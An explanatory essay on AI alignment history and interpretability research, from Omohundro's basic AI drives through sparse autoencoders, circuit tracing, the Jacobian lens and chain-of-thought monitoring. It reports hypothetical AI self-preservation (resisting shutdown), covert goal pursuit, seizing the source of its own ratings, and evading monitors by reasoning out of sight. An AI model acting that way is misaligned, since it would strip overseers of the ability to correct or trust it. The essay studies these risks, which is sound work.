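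If Hanson was right, even a well-designed AI would be hard to understand as a whole. Each entry in Cyc is a readable statement that someone wrote, but nobody can keep track of all of them or foresee every conclusion the program will draw from them. Hanson also expected progress to come from many groups adding to and sharing such content, which would make a sudden leap by one system less likely. Without such a leap, people would have more chances to correct mistakes, and getting the first powerful AI exactly right would matter less.

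### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, tried to predict how advanced AI would behave without knowing anything about its design. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he considers a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he argues, it will resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. It will also try to obtain more computing power to play better. He calls such tendencies drives. They need not be part of the original goal, since they are useful for almost any goal.

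A system would also try to keep its goal, for the same reason that Yudkowsky would refuse the pill. A chess robot that started to pursue music would win fewer games, so the change would be a mistake by the standards of its present goal. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, a system might benefit from changing its goals if this made its threats more convincing.

"The Basic AI Drives" (2008) argued that sufficiently powerful systems that pursue goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps them reach their goals. The paper applied this argument to neural networks, evolved programs and logic-based systems alike. The prediction doesn't require understanding a system's internal workings, since it depends only on what is useful for reaching a goal. But the argument can't establish whether a particular network has a goal in the required sense, or what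 that goal is. Designers may also be able to counteract the predicted tendency, but they would need to know something about the system to do so.

Yudkowsky had warned against general claims about what AIs will want, because possible minds differ so much. Omohundro partly avoided this problem by starting with whatever goal a system has and asking what would help the system achieve it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later cited Omohundro's work on goals and resources in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

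### Moral rules for ordinary machines

Other writers were more concerned with nearer-term machines. In *Moral Machines* (2008), the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen asked how to make robots and software take moral considerations into account, even if these systems were far less intelligent than people.

Wallach and Allen described two basic approaches to making machines behave ethically. In the top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or a list of rules and translate it into a program. People can read the rules, but the rules may conflict, and a program told to do whatever has the best consequences could go on calculating consequences for ever. In the bottom-up approach, designers let a machine learn acceptable behaviour from experience, somewhat as a child does. The machine may cope better with situations that no rule covers, but its designers have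 less control over what it learns. Wallach and Allen expected machines to need a combination of both.

Allen's short reply to Yudkowsky appeared in 2012 alongside a version of the chapter. Allen read Yudkowsky as saying that people should be neither terrified of superhuman AI nor naive about how hard it would be to make it friendly. *Moral Machines* agreed with Yudkowsky that good behaviour would not come about by itself, but differed from him over which machines to worry about. A design that combines rules with learning may be good enough for a delivery robot that people can switch off and repair, though it falls well short of the proof Yudkowsky hoped for.

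### A lawsuit against a bank

A few years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed both concerns in a chapter on the ethics of AI. They argued that engineers could not check a highly intelligent general system's behaviour in every situation in advance, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also thought that people should be able to inspect much simpler systems that were taking over social roles, such as a machine learning system that a bank uses to decide on mortgages.

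In their example, a rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program receives no information about race. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When investigators submit applications from black and white applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

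The explanation might be that the program uses addresses. Suppose 60% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants have lived in certain poor areas, and the program refuses everyone who has. It will then refuse black applicants six times as often as white ones without ever receiving anyone's race. (These percentages are invented too.)

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that if a program for judging loan applications was a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution, it might be nearly impossible to find out why or even how it reached its decisions. They preferred decision trees and Bayesian networks, which programmers can inspect more easily. A Bayesian network is a diagram of facts, such as a person's address and whether she repays a loan. Arrows connect the facts that are directly related, and each fact has a table of probabilities. In either kind of model, an auditor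 could find where an applicant's previous address affects the decision.

Decision trees and Bayesian networks can both learn from data, so this was again not an argument for writing every rule by hand. The advantage also shrinks when many trees vote together, and an auditor who finds a list of addresses still has to work out what those areas have in common. With a neural network, she could submit the same application twice, changing only the address. If the answer changed, she would have found the cause without reading the weights, but she would have had to suspect the address first.

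## How did those expectations fare when deep learning succeeded?

From about 2012, researchers made rapid progress with deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Today's leading AI systems come from this work, so the field came to rely on a technique that Yudkowsky had called unsuited to Friendly AI. He had made several claims about such systems, and some proved much more accurate than others.

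### Did Yudkowsky expect neural networks to work?

Critics on the discussion site LessWrong have collected his remarks from around 2008. He wrote that he was "no fan of neurons" and that networks had gone thirty years without producing real AI. He said a network trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He also mocked people who built something complicated and interconnected because the brain is, then waited for intelligence to appear. The critics conclude that he expected little from neural networks and was simply wrong.

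Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. In Branwen's reading, Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody could see how they reached their decisions, which would make them extremely hard to trust with great power. Branwen thinks Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as nearly everyone did. In 2008, even Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the keenest promoters of neural networks, had little more to show than wins in contests at reading handwritten digits. The one person Branwen exempts is Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, though even Legg expected neuroscience to contribute more than it did.

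Each reading explains part of the record. If Yudkowsky doubted that networks would work, that explains his tone and why he conceded that copying a brain or simulating evolution would eventually create intelligence, but did not concede the same about networks. Branwen's reading explains why the 2008 chapter counted networks among the most powerful techniques of the time, and why Yudkowsky said that thirty years of failure did not prove anything by itself. His defenders also point to his enthusiasm for the running robot with twenty neurons, but this is weaker evidence because the robot's builders understood every neuron, while the networks that later succeeded were the kind nobody understood.

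One defender suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen the success of neural networks, he would have kept it to himself for safety reasons. A critic answered that someone who wants to keep quiet about a technique can avoid the subject, but Yudkowsky kept bringing it up to mock it. The critic added that Yudkowsky could have published a scrambled prediction and unscrambled it later as proof. Neither pointed to such a prediction.

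The critics have the better case on this point. Calling the mistake one of "timing" understates it, because his view of what was likely to work affected what he and his colleagues studied. His own argument that computing power can substitute for understanding describes what happened next, though he apparently didn't expect neural networks to be the example.

### A conversation in October 2013

By 2013 the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 27 October that year, Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed its strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford. In a summary of the disagreements, MIRI (2014) explains that it edited and paraphrased the transcript.

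In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) also released, Yudkowsky says neural networks are still around but "lost". Steinhardt objects that they are the hottest thing in the field. A year earlier, a deep network had won the best-known contest for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Yudkowsky answers that the newer networks are different because researchers can see what categories are forming in the middle layers. He thought the mystique had faded and people now liked systems with transparent internals. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that he had been wrong only about timing, and they were also too optimistic about transparency.

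His general account of how AI develops was more accurate. He said people first look for an algorithm that performs well and only then try to see how it works. If that proves hard, they give up on understanding it and use it anyway. Steinhardt thought that performance and understanding advanced together, since researchers have to partly understand a system to debug it.

Yudkowsky wanted transparency because he trusted tests only for cases like the ones tested. If someone draws 1,000 good items from a barrel, he said, the next item from that barrel has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being bad. But a far more powerful AI would face situations that no test had covered, and people who can't look inside a system know only how it did on past cases, for example that it recognised the last 1,000 cats.

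Yudkowsky was willing to accept some learned components. When Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might train and sell, Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable putting one into a Friendly AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the component only supplied beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about learned components that chose actions, especially changes to the AI's own program. His earlier writing drew a similar distinction between learning facts and learning goals.

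Amodei was more hopeful about looking inside an AI. He and Yudkowsky discussed a question-answering AI that is asked to design a facility for making a malaria cure. Its design includes the code for a second, smaller AI, because that also helps to cure malaria. Amodei expected that tools for printing out the first AI's internal state would reveal this. Yudkowsky replied that the extra part might appear in the printout as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", or that the explanation might be too long for anyone to follow. Today's large networks are even harder to read, since most of their parts have no label at all.

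Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of their disagreement. As MIRI summarises it, Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI, while Yudkowsky thought that such states are often opaque at first and become partly transparent only later. So far Yudkowsky has been closer to the truth. Companies began selling large language models when researchers could explain very little of what went on inside them, and researchers explained fragments only afterwards. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he treats the problem as unsolved.

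Neither Steinhardt nor Yudkowsky foresaw what a question-answering AI would look like. Steinhardt described a system that turns an English question into a logical formula and looks up the answer in a database, and said that Amodei found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought that a powerful system with no goals would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Within a decade, language models could answer questions on almost any subject, without a readable database and before anyone had built a Friendly AI. However, Yudkowsky was talking about a much more capable system than those early models, and it is unclear whether language models have goals.

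### Powerful techniques that nobody can read

In the first half of Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario, researchers have powerful techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI. This describes deep learning well. People spent years improving neural networks because the networks performed well, and the results are powerful, widely available and largely unreadable.

The second half, in which the same techniques cannot produce a Friendly AI without decades of new work, is harder to judge. Yudkowsky had warned against leaving friendliness until last, but developers of language models do something like that when they train a text predictor to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training works well enough that millions of people use the models every day, though it also fails in odd ways, as with the requests reworded in the past tense. It has therefore been more useful than the chapter suggested.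 But Yudkowsky wanted a method that would still work in an AI more capable than its makers, and nobody has yet been able to test whether this training would.

His expectation of a sudden jump has not been settled either. In 2013 he said he would be much more optimistic if AI caused a series of gradually larger disasters that people could plot on a chart, because civilisation could then learn from them. Language models have improved through many versions, and developers have been able to study the faults of one before releasing the next, which is closer to the situation he said would encourage him. However, he expected the jump to come from an AI that rewrites itself, so years of steady progress by human developers are only weak evidence against such a jump.

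### Did machines turn out to be literal-minded?

An old worry about AI was that it would do exactly what its code said, whatever its makers had meant. Nate Soares, who led MIRI after Muehlhauser, illustrated this in a 2017 talk with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Suppose the broom tries to get the highest score from this line:

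```
score = 1 if cauldron_is_full else 0
```

If the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket of water might raise this to 0.999, so it fetches one, and then another. (The numbers are invented.) Flooding doesn't lower the score, because the line has no term for floods. If the programmer subtracts 1 for a flood, an extra bucket that causes one lowers the expected score to 0.999 − 1, or −0.001. But people care about many things besides avoiding floods, and the programmer would have to think of all of them.

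*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models are evidence against this worry. OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and it generally gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett infers that developers were close to having a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, which MIRI had described as hard to obtain. He cites Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that MIRI had expected two difficulties, specifying what people want and making an AI pursue it, and that the first now looked easier.

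Steinhardt and Amodei had made a related objection in 2013, when Yudkowsky brought up the AI that covers everything with smiley faces. They said a machine able to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy, and that it would be strange for its designers to give it such a crude goal.

Yudkowsky replied to arguments like Barnett's that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to pursue those things. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual-motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but do not solve the main problem. His 2008 chapter supports him, since it had already separated understanding from motive. In the transcript published by MIRI, he says that the smile-making AI "totally understood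 the difference" between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers were the ones who had misunderstood.

This answers people who think he expected stupid machines, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, who had explicitly set that claim aside. Other participants addressed the disagreement more directly. One pointed out that a few lines of code could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, but nobody would call this progress on alignment. Another replied that a stranger would be slow and lack most of the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself and follow its reasoning. Yudkowsky objected that any source of ratings has to exist physically, so a powerful AI might take control of it, for example by drugging the person who presses the approval button. Barnett was more hopeful, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and people could use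 other tools to help supervise.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded another commenter's quip that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett suspects that much of the old pessimism came from expecting machines to understand language only just before they became too powerful to correct, which would be too late to help anyone align them.

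Barnett is right that the broom is a poor picture of today's language models, partly because their developers never wrote down a goal for them to follow. Developers use the loss only during training, and the finished network contains no line like the broom's score that someone could check for missing terms. This removes the danger of a badly written line, but it also means nobody can look up the model's goal, if it has one. Yudkowsky's story about the tanks describes this problem better than the broom does.

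The same difficulty affects his reply to Barnett. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts what people prefer and does not share those preferences. Good behaviour is consistent with either, just as several methods of adding can produce the right answer to a sum. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell the difference, and they can't yet do so reliably.

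### From transparent designs to inscrutable matrices

In 2013 MIRI still hoped to design a safe AI from the ground up. Yudkowsky wanted its values to come from a transparent rule for working out what it should value. He guessed that getting this rule right would be 10% of the work, and the other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the system improved itself. Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised algorithms, and he did not claim that MIRI's approach was the most likely way for it to arrive.

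In 2016 MIRI started a second research programme, alongside its older mathematical work, on how to align advanced systems if they resembled the machine learning of the day. It is less clear when Yudkowsky himself changed his mind about neural networks. One reader searched his published writing and could not find the moment, but remembered him still expressing doubts on Facebook some time between 2014 and 2017. Another had heard that he was surprised in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

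By 2022 he was writing about the "giant inscrutable matrices" inside modern AI. (A matrix is a table of numbers, and programmers usually store a network's weights in matrices.) In a 2023 talk he used nearly the same phrase and said that developers nudge these numbers towards better performance until the system inexplicably starts working. He also guessed that AI smarter than humanity was between zero and two major breakthroughs away. In 2008 he had complained that people who liked neural networks did not understand them. He still had that complaint, but he no longer doubted that the networks worked.

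He had also lowered his demands since 2008, when he hoped for a formal proof. In a 2022 essay that Barnett quotes, he asked only for a practical method that would almost certainly stop a powerful AI from killing everyone, not for provable or perfect alignment. He thought existing techniques could not achieve even this.

MIRI, a foundational research organisation, changed its priorities accordingly, and by the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it was moving into policy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superhuman AI with present methods. One chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", much like Amodei's comparison with growing a plant. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2013 about how easily people would be able to see inside an AI. They now describe the problem in much the same way, but Amodei's company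 continues to build such systems while its researchers try to learn how to interpret them.

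## How much of a large model can researchers read today?

As of late 2026, researchers can often tell which concepts a commercial language model is using as it processes a text, and sometimes they can trace how those concepts lead to the answer. They cannot fully read any large model, and when their tools find nothing worrying, they cannot be sure the tools haven't missed something.

Most of these tools work on activations rather than weights. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers that each layer updates. Researchers want to know what these activations represent and how the model uses them.

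### Splitting activations into features

Because of superposition, most neurons carry a mixture of features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It converts an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the simplest version, training minimises

(distance between original and rebuilt activation)<sup>2</sup> + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

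The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature strength, so that the autoencoder represents each activation with only a few features. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the activation is an arrow of length 1 that points the same way as feature A. The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly from A alone, at strength 1. It can also rebuild it exactly from A's neighbours, B and E, at strength 1.62 each, because their sideways parts cancel out. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for A alone and 0.32 for B and E together, so training favours A, the correct answer. But A at strength 0.95 gives a lower total, because the penalty falls to 0.095 and the error adds only 0.0025. An autoencoder therefore tends to lose a little of each activation even when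 it has found the right features.

The features come without names, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common, or get another AI model to do it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One responds to hedging or hesitation, and another to genres of music that express discontent. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

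Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's results against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, and published largely negative results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones users had disguised to get past its safety training. The data also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question.

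The researchers compared the autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, much like the bank's neuron, with weights learned from labelled examples. It classified nearly every example correctly, even when harmful intent was disguised in ways absent from its training. No single autoencoder feature could classify even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoders had discarded information about harmful intent.

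The features did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also catch such problems. Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept them as a tool and did not call them useless. Others have continued the research, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, includes early work on a new variety of sparse autoencoder.

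The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders, because they are supposed to find things nobody was looking for, while a linear probe can find only what someone has thought of and collected examples of. Still, the DeepMind team had chosen the test because they expected autoencoders to cope well with unfamiliar disguises, and the autoencoders did not.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), finding that the features depend on the size of the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed, but many of the larger autoencoders' features were combinations. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A network may have no single correct list of features, unlike a program, whose source code has a definite list of variables.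 Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model's "true concepts" exist. In that case the figure of 3% is only a rough indication, because nobody can define the total exactly.

### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for showing how a model gets from one active feature to another, which a list of the features does not show. It produces a diagram called an attribution graph. Anthropic used this method to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

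The researchers first train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. The substitute predicts those layers' outputs using sparse features that people can try to label. The researchers then run the original model on one prompt and record how its attention was divided among the parts of the text. They hold these proportions fixed and add a correction wherever the substitute's predictions were wrong. With attention fixed, a computer can calculate how much each feature contributed to every later one by multiplying and adding.

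For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", suppose the "Dallas" feature has an invented strength of 2 and connects to the "Texas" feature with an invented weight of 0.4. It then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to "Texas". The computer repeats this calculation for all the active features and removes the weak connections. As Amodei describes, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The diagram could still have reflected a peculiarity of the substitute, so the researchers also intervened in the original model. When they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, it output "Sacramento".

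The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. Because they hold attention fixed, the diagram cannot explain why the model attended to "Dallas". The corrections for whatever the substitute failed to capture have no labels. Each diagram covers only one prompt, so a diagram for Dallas doesn't establish how the model handles a question about Marseille. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of both sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs carefully.

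### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a cheaper method that needs no second network. They asked what a small change to an activation would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer they calculated

J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in this layer's activation)

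over a thousand texts. J is a large table of numbers, because every number in the activation can affect every number at the end. If researchers multiply an activation by J and then apply the model's own output step, they get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Mathematicians call a table of this kind a Jacobian, so the researchers named the tool the Jacobian lens.

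The average matters because many effects are specific to one text. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, and the score for "the" by 5, −5 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens links this direction with "spider" but not with "the".

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and in the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, the researchers measured how far the activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered "6". On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5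 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end. In another test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the list in several layers.

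The researchers call activations that a few of these word directions can make up the J-space. They wanted to know whether it plays a special part in the model's reasoning, or whether any direction that stood for the same concept would work as well. For concepts such as China, they averaged the activations from many prompts that implied China without naming it, and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction for China that did not come from the lens. They split it into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of its variation, and a much larger part outside. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 questions:

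| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Directions from the lens itself | 60% |
| The part of the new directions inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The small part produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the large part acted mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

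The same experiments show that the lens leaves out much of the model's activity. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and it typically held about 25 active word directions at a time. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the language was French, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It evidently had another representation of the language that the swap did not change.

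The lens sometimes misses information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning, but not for routine processing. They can't yet predict which tasks will need it, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass it if training had made the behaviour routine enough.

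The lens can also name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader has to guess how they are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later readings either.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's attempt to repeat the work. Nanda led the study of the modular addition network and now runs Google DeepMind's team for interpreting language models. He and two junior colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Several results held up, including those on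 text in different languages, though some effects were weaker. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was less capable or because the team made a mistake.

The results for questions with an unspoken middle step were ambiguous. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus "capital city", swapping "France" for "China" also shifts the answer directly, so the swap could work even if the model did not reason in two steps. In Qwen, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the middle step, which fits this simpler explanation. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for it in Claude and found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the middle step first.

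Nanda believes that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. But he expects many false positives, and recommends using the lens more to suggest explanations of odd behaviour than to confirm them. The lens is at least easy to try, because one built from ten short texts works nearly as well as one built from a thousand.

### Turning activations into sentences

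A list of single words leaves much to the reader's imagination. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary prose, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt activation, the higher the reward for the description. They measured success by

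1 − (average error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average error of always guessing the mean)

which is 0 if the descriptions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. Both copies began by learning from summaries of text that Claude had written, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers tested the descriptions on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, then pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference between them. About half the time, the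 new line's ending matched the edit, for example with "a ferocious mouse".

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers could check this finding without trusting the descriptions.

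Such checks are necessary because the descriptions often contain false details. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, for instance, the description may refer to a particular king whom the text does not name. This can happen because the training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, and a false detail can help as much as a true one if it always occurs with the same kind of activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

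### Training networks to be readable

Researchers use all these methods to interpret a network after ordinary training. In November 2025 OpenAI reported an attempt to train networks that would be easier to read from the start. During training, the researchers kept setting all but the largest weights to zero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, so a job was less likely to be spread over the whole network.

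The small circuit that matches quotation marks came from one of these networks. The circuits OpenAI's researchers found in these networks for a set of simple programming tasks were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those for the same tasks in ordinary networks with similar loss.

The researchers estimate that a readable network of this kind needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary one of the same ability. At that rate, a readable equivalent of a model that cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The researchers also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas commercial models have billions or trillions. They suggest using small readable networks to help explain parts of ordinary ones, but have only preliminary results.

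Developers are therefore unlikely to replace today's large models with readable ones soon. The experiment is valuable mainly because it shows that some of the complexity is avoidable. Models can do the same simple tasks with much smaller circuits if they are trained to.

### What models write before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it without special tools. It often contributes to the answer, but it can be misleading. In one case, Claude wrote that it had calculated a cosine, and researchers found no trace of the calculation.

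In one of the J-space experiments, Gurnee and colleagues repeatedly removed the ten most active word directions while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. The model's performance dropped much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text and read them back. When a model depends on its written working in this way, that text is part of its computation, and an observer can read it.

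Nanda explains why this may not last. A model can perform only a limited number of steps in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results when a problem is hard. More capable models can do more in a single pass and need to write less. Opus 4.5 already worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing 21 or 42. Future models might also reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave no text to read. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, had decreased monitorability, meaning that its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Nanda would expect a drop like this, but this is only one model, and the drop could have several causes.

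### How much should anyone expect?

Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he worried that AI might advance so quickly that even 2027 would be too late.

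A few weeks earlier, Smith and colleagues had taken a more modest view. They doubted that anyone would get sparse autoencoders to reveal a model's true concepts, and proposed judging tools by whether they help with particular jobs. An imperfect understanding of a model may be enough to debug a strange failure or notice that the model is deceiving someone. Their most encouraging result came from linear probes, an old and simple technique, which they recommend for monitoring that needs little computation.

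Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They argued that years of work on neurons and circuits had produced little of practical use, and that the aim itself was mistaken. In their view, large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out too much of what produces a model's behaviour. They wanted researchers to work from the top down instead, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network that correspond to things people care about, such as honesty.

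Later results support part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case. Researchers can use the Jacobian lens and linear probes to find directions across a whole activation without understanding individual neurons. Nanda describes the lens as a way to find a model's variables rather than the steps that compute them. But Hendrycks and Hiscott were too dismissive of mechanisms. In the Dallas example, researchers found intermediate steps and changed the answer by changing one of them. People also repair operating systems without a short explanation of the whole. Still, the examples from large models cover a tiny share of what those models do, so nobody has shown that such successes can be combined to understand a whole model.

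Detecting most problems reliably is hard even for a good tool. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a tool flags 90% of the deceptive conversations and 1% of the honest ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would be deceptive. A company could still use the tool to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

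Missed problems are harder to deal with than false alarms. Researchers can plant flaws in a model and count how often a tool finds them, but flaws that arise on their own may look different inside the network, and nobody has a list of them to test against. Nanda would not be surprised if the lens failed to help in a particular investigation, and says basically no existing technique is reliable enough to make such a failure surprising. Less than a year before Anthropic's target date, Gurnee and colleagues were not willing to claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

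## Does opacity mean that AI cannot be controlled?

Nobody understands a large language model well enough to explain most of its answers. But companies direct such models every day, retrain them when they misbehave and can switch them off. Some writers on AI think people cannot control what they don't understand, while others think developers already have more control over a neural network than anyone has over a person.

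### No understanding, no control

Yudkowsky and Soares make the bleakest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has roughly these premises:

- Training selects for behaviour, and nobody chooses or can read the goals that come to produce it.
- Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.
- A machine far more intelligent than people could stop them from correcting it.
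- Developers would therefore have to get its goals right at the first attempt, without being able to check them.

They conclude that nobody should build such a machine with present methods. Their argument depends on both the machine being opaque and people losing the ability to correct it. If people could read the machine's goals, they could check them before giving it any power. They could also wait for a bad goal to appear and then retrain the machine, if they could always correct it. Developers already do this with today's models, so the argument doesn't imply that those models are beyond control.

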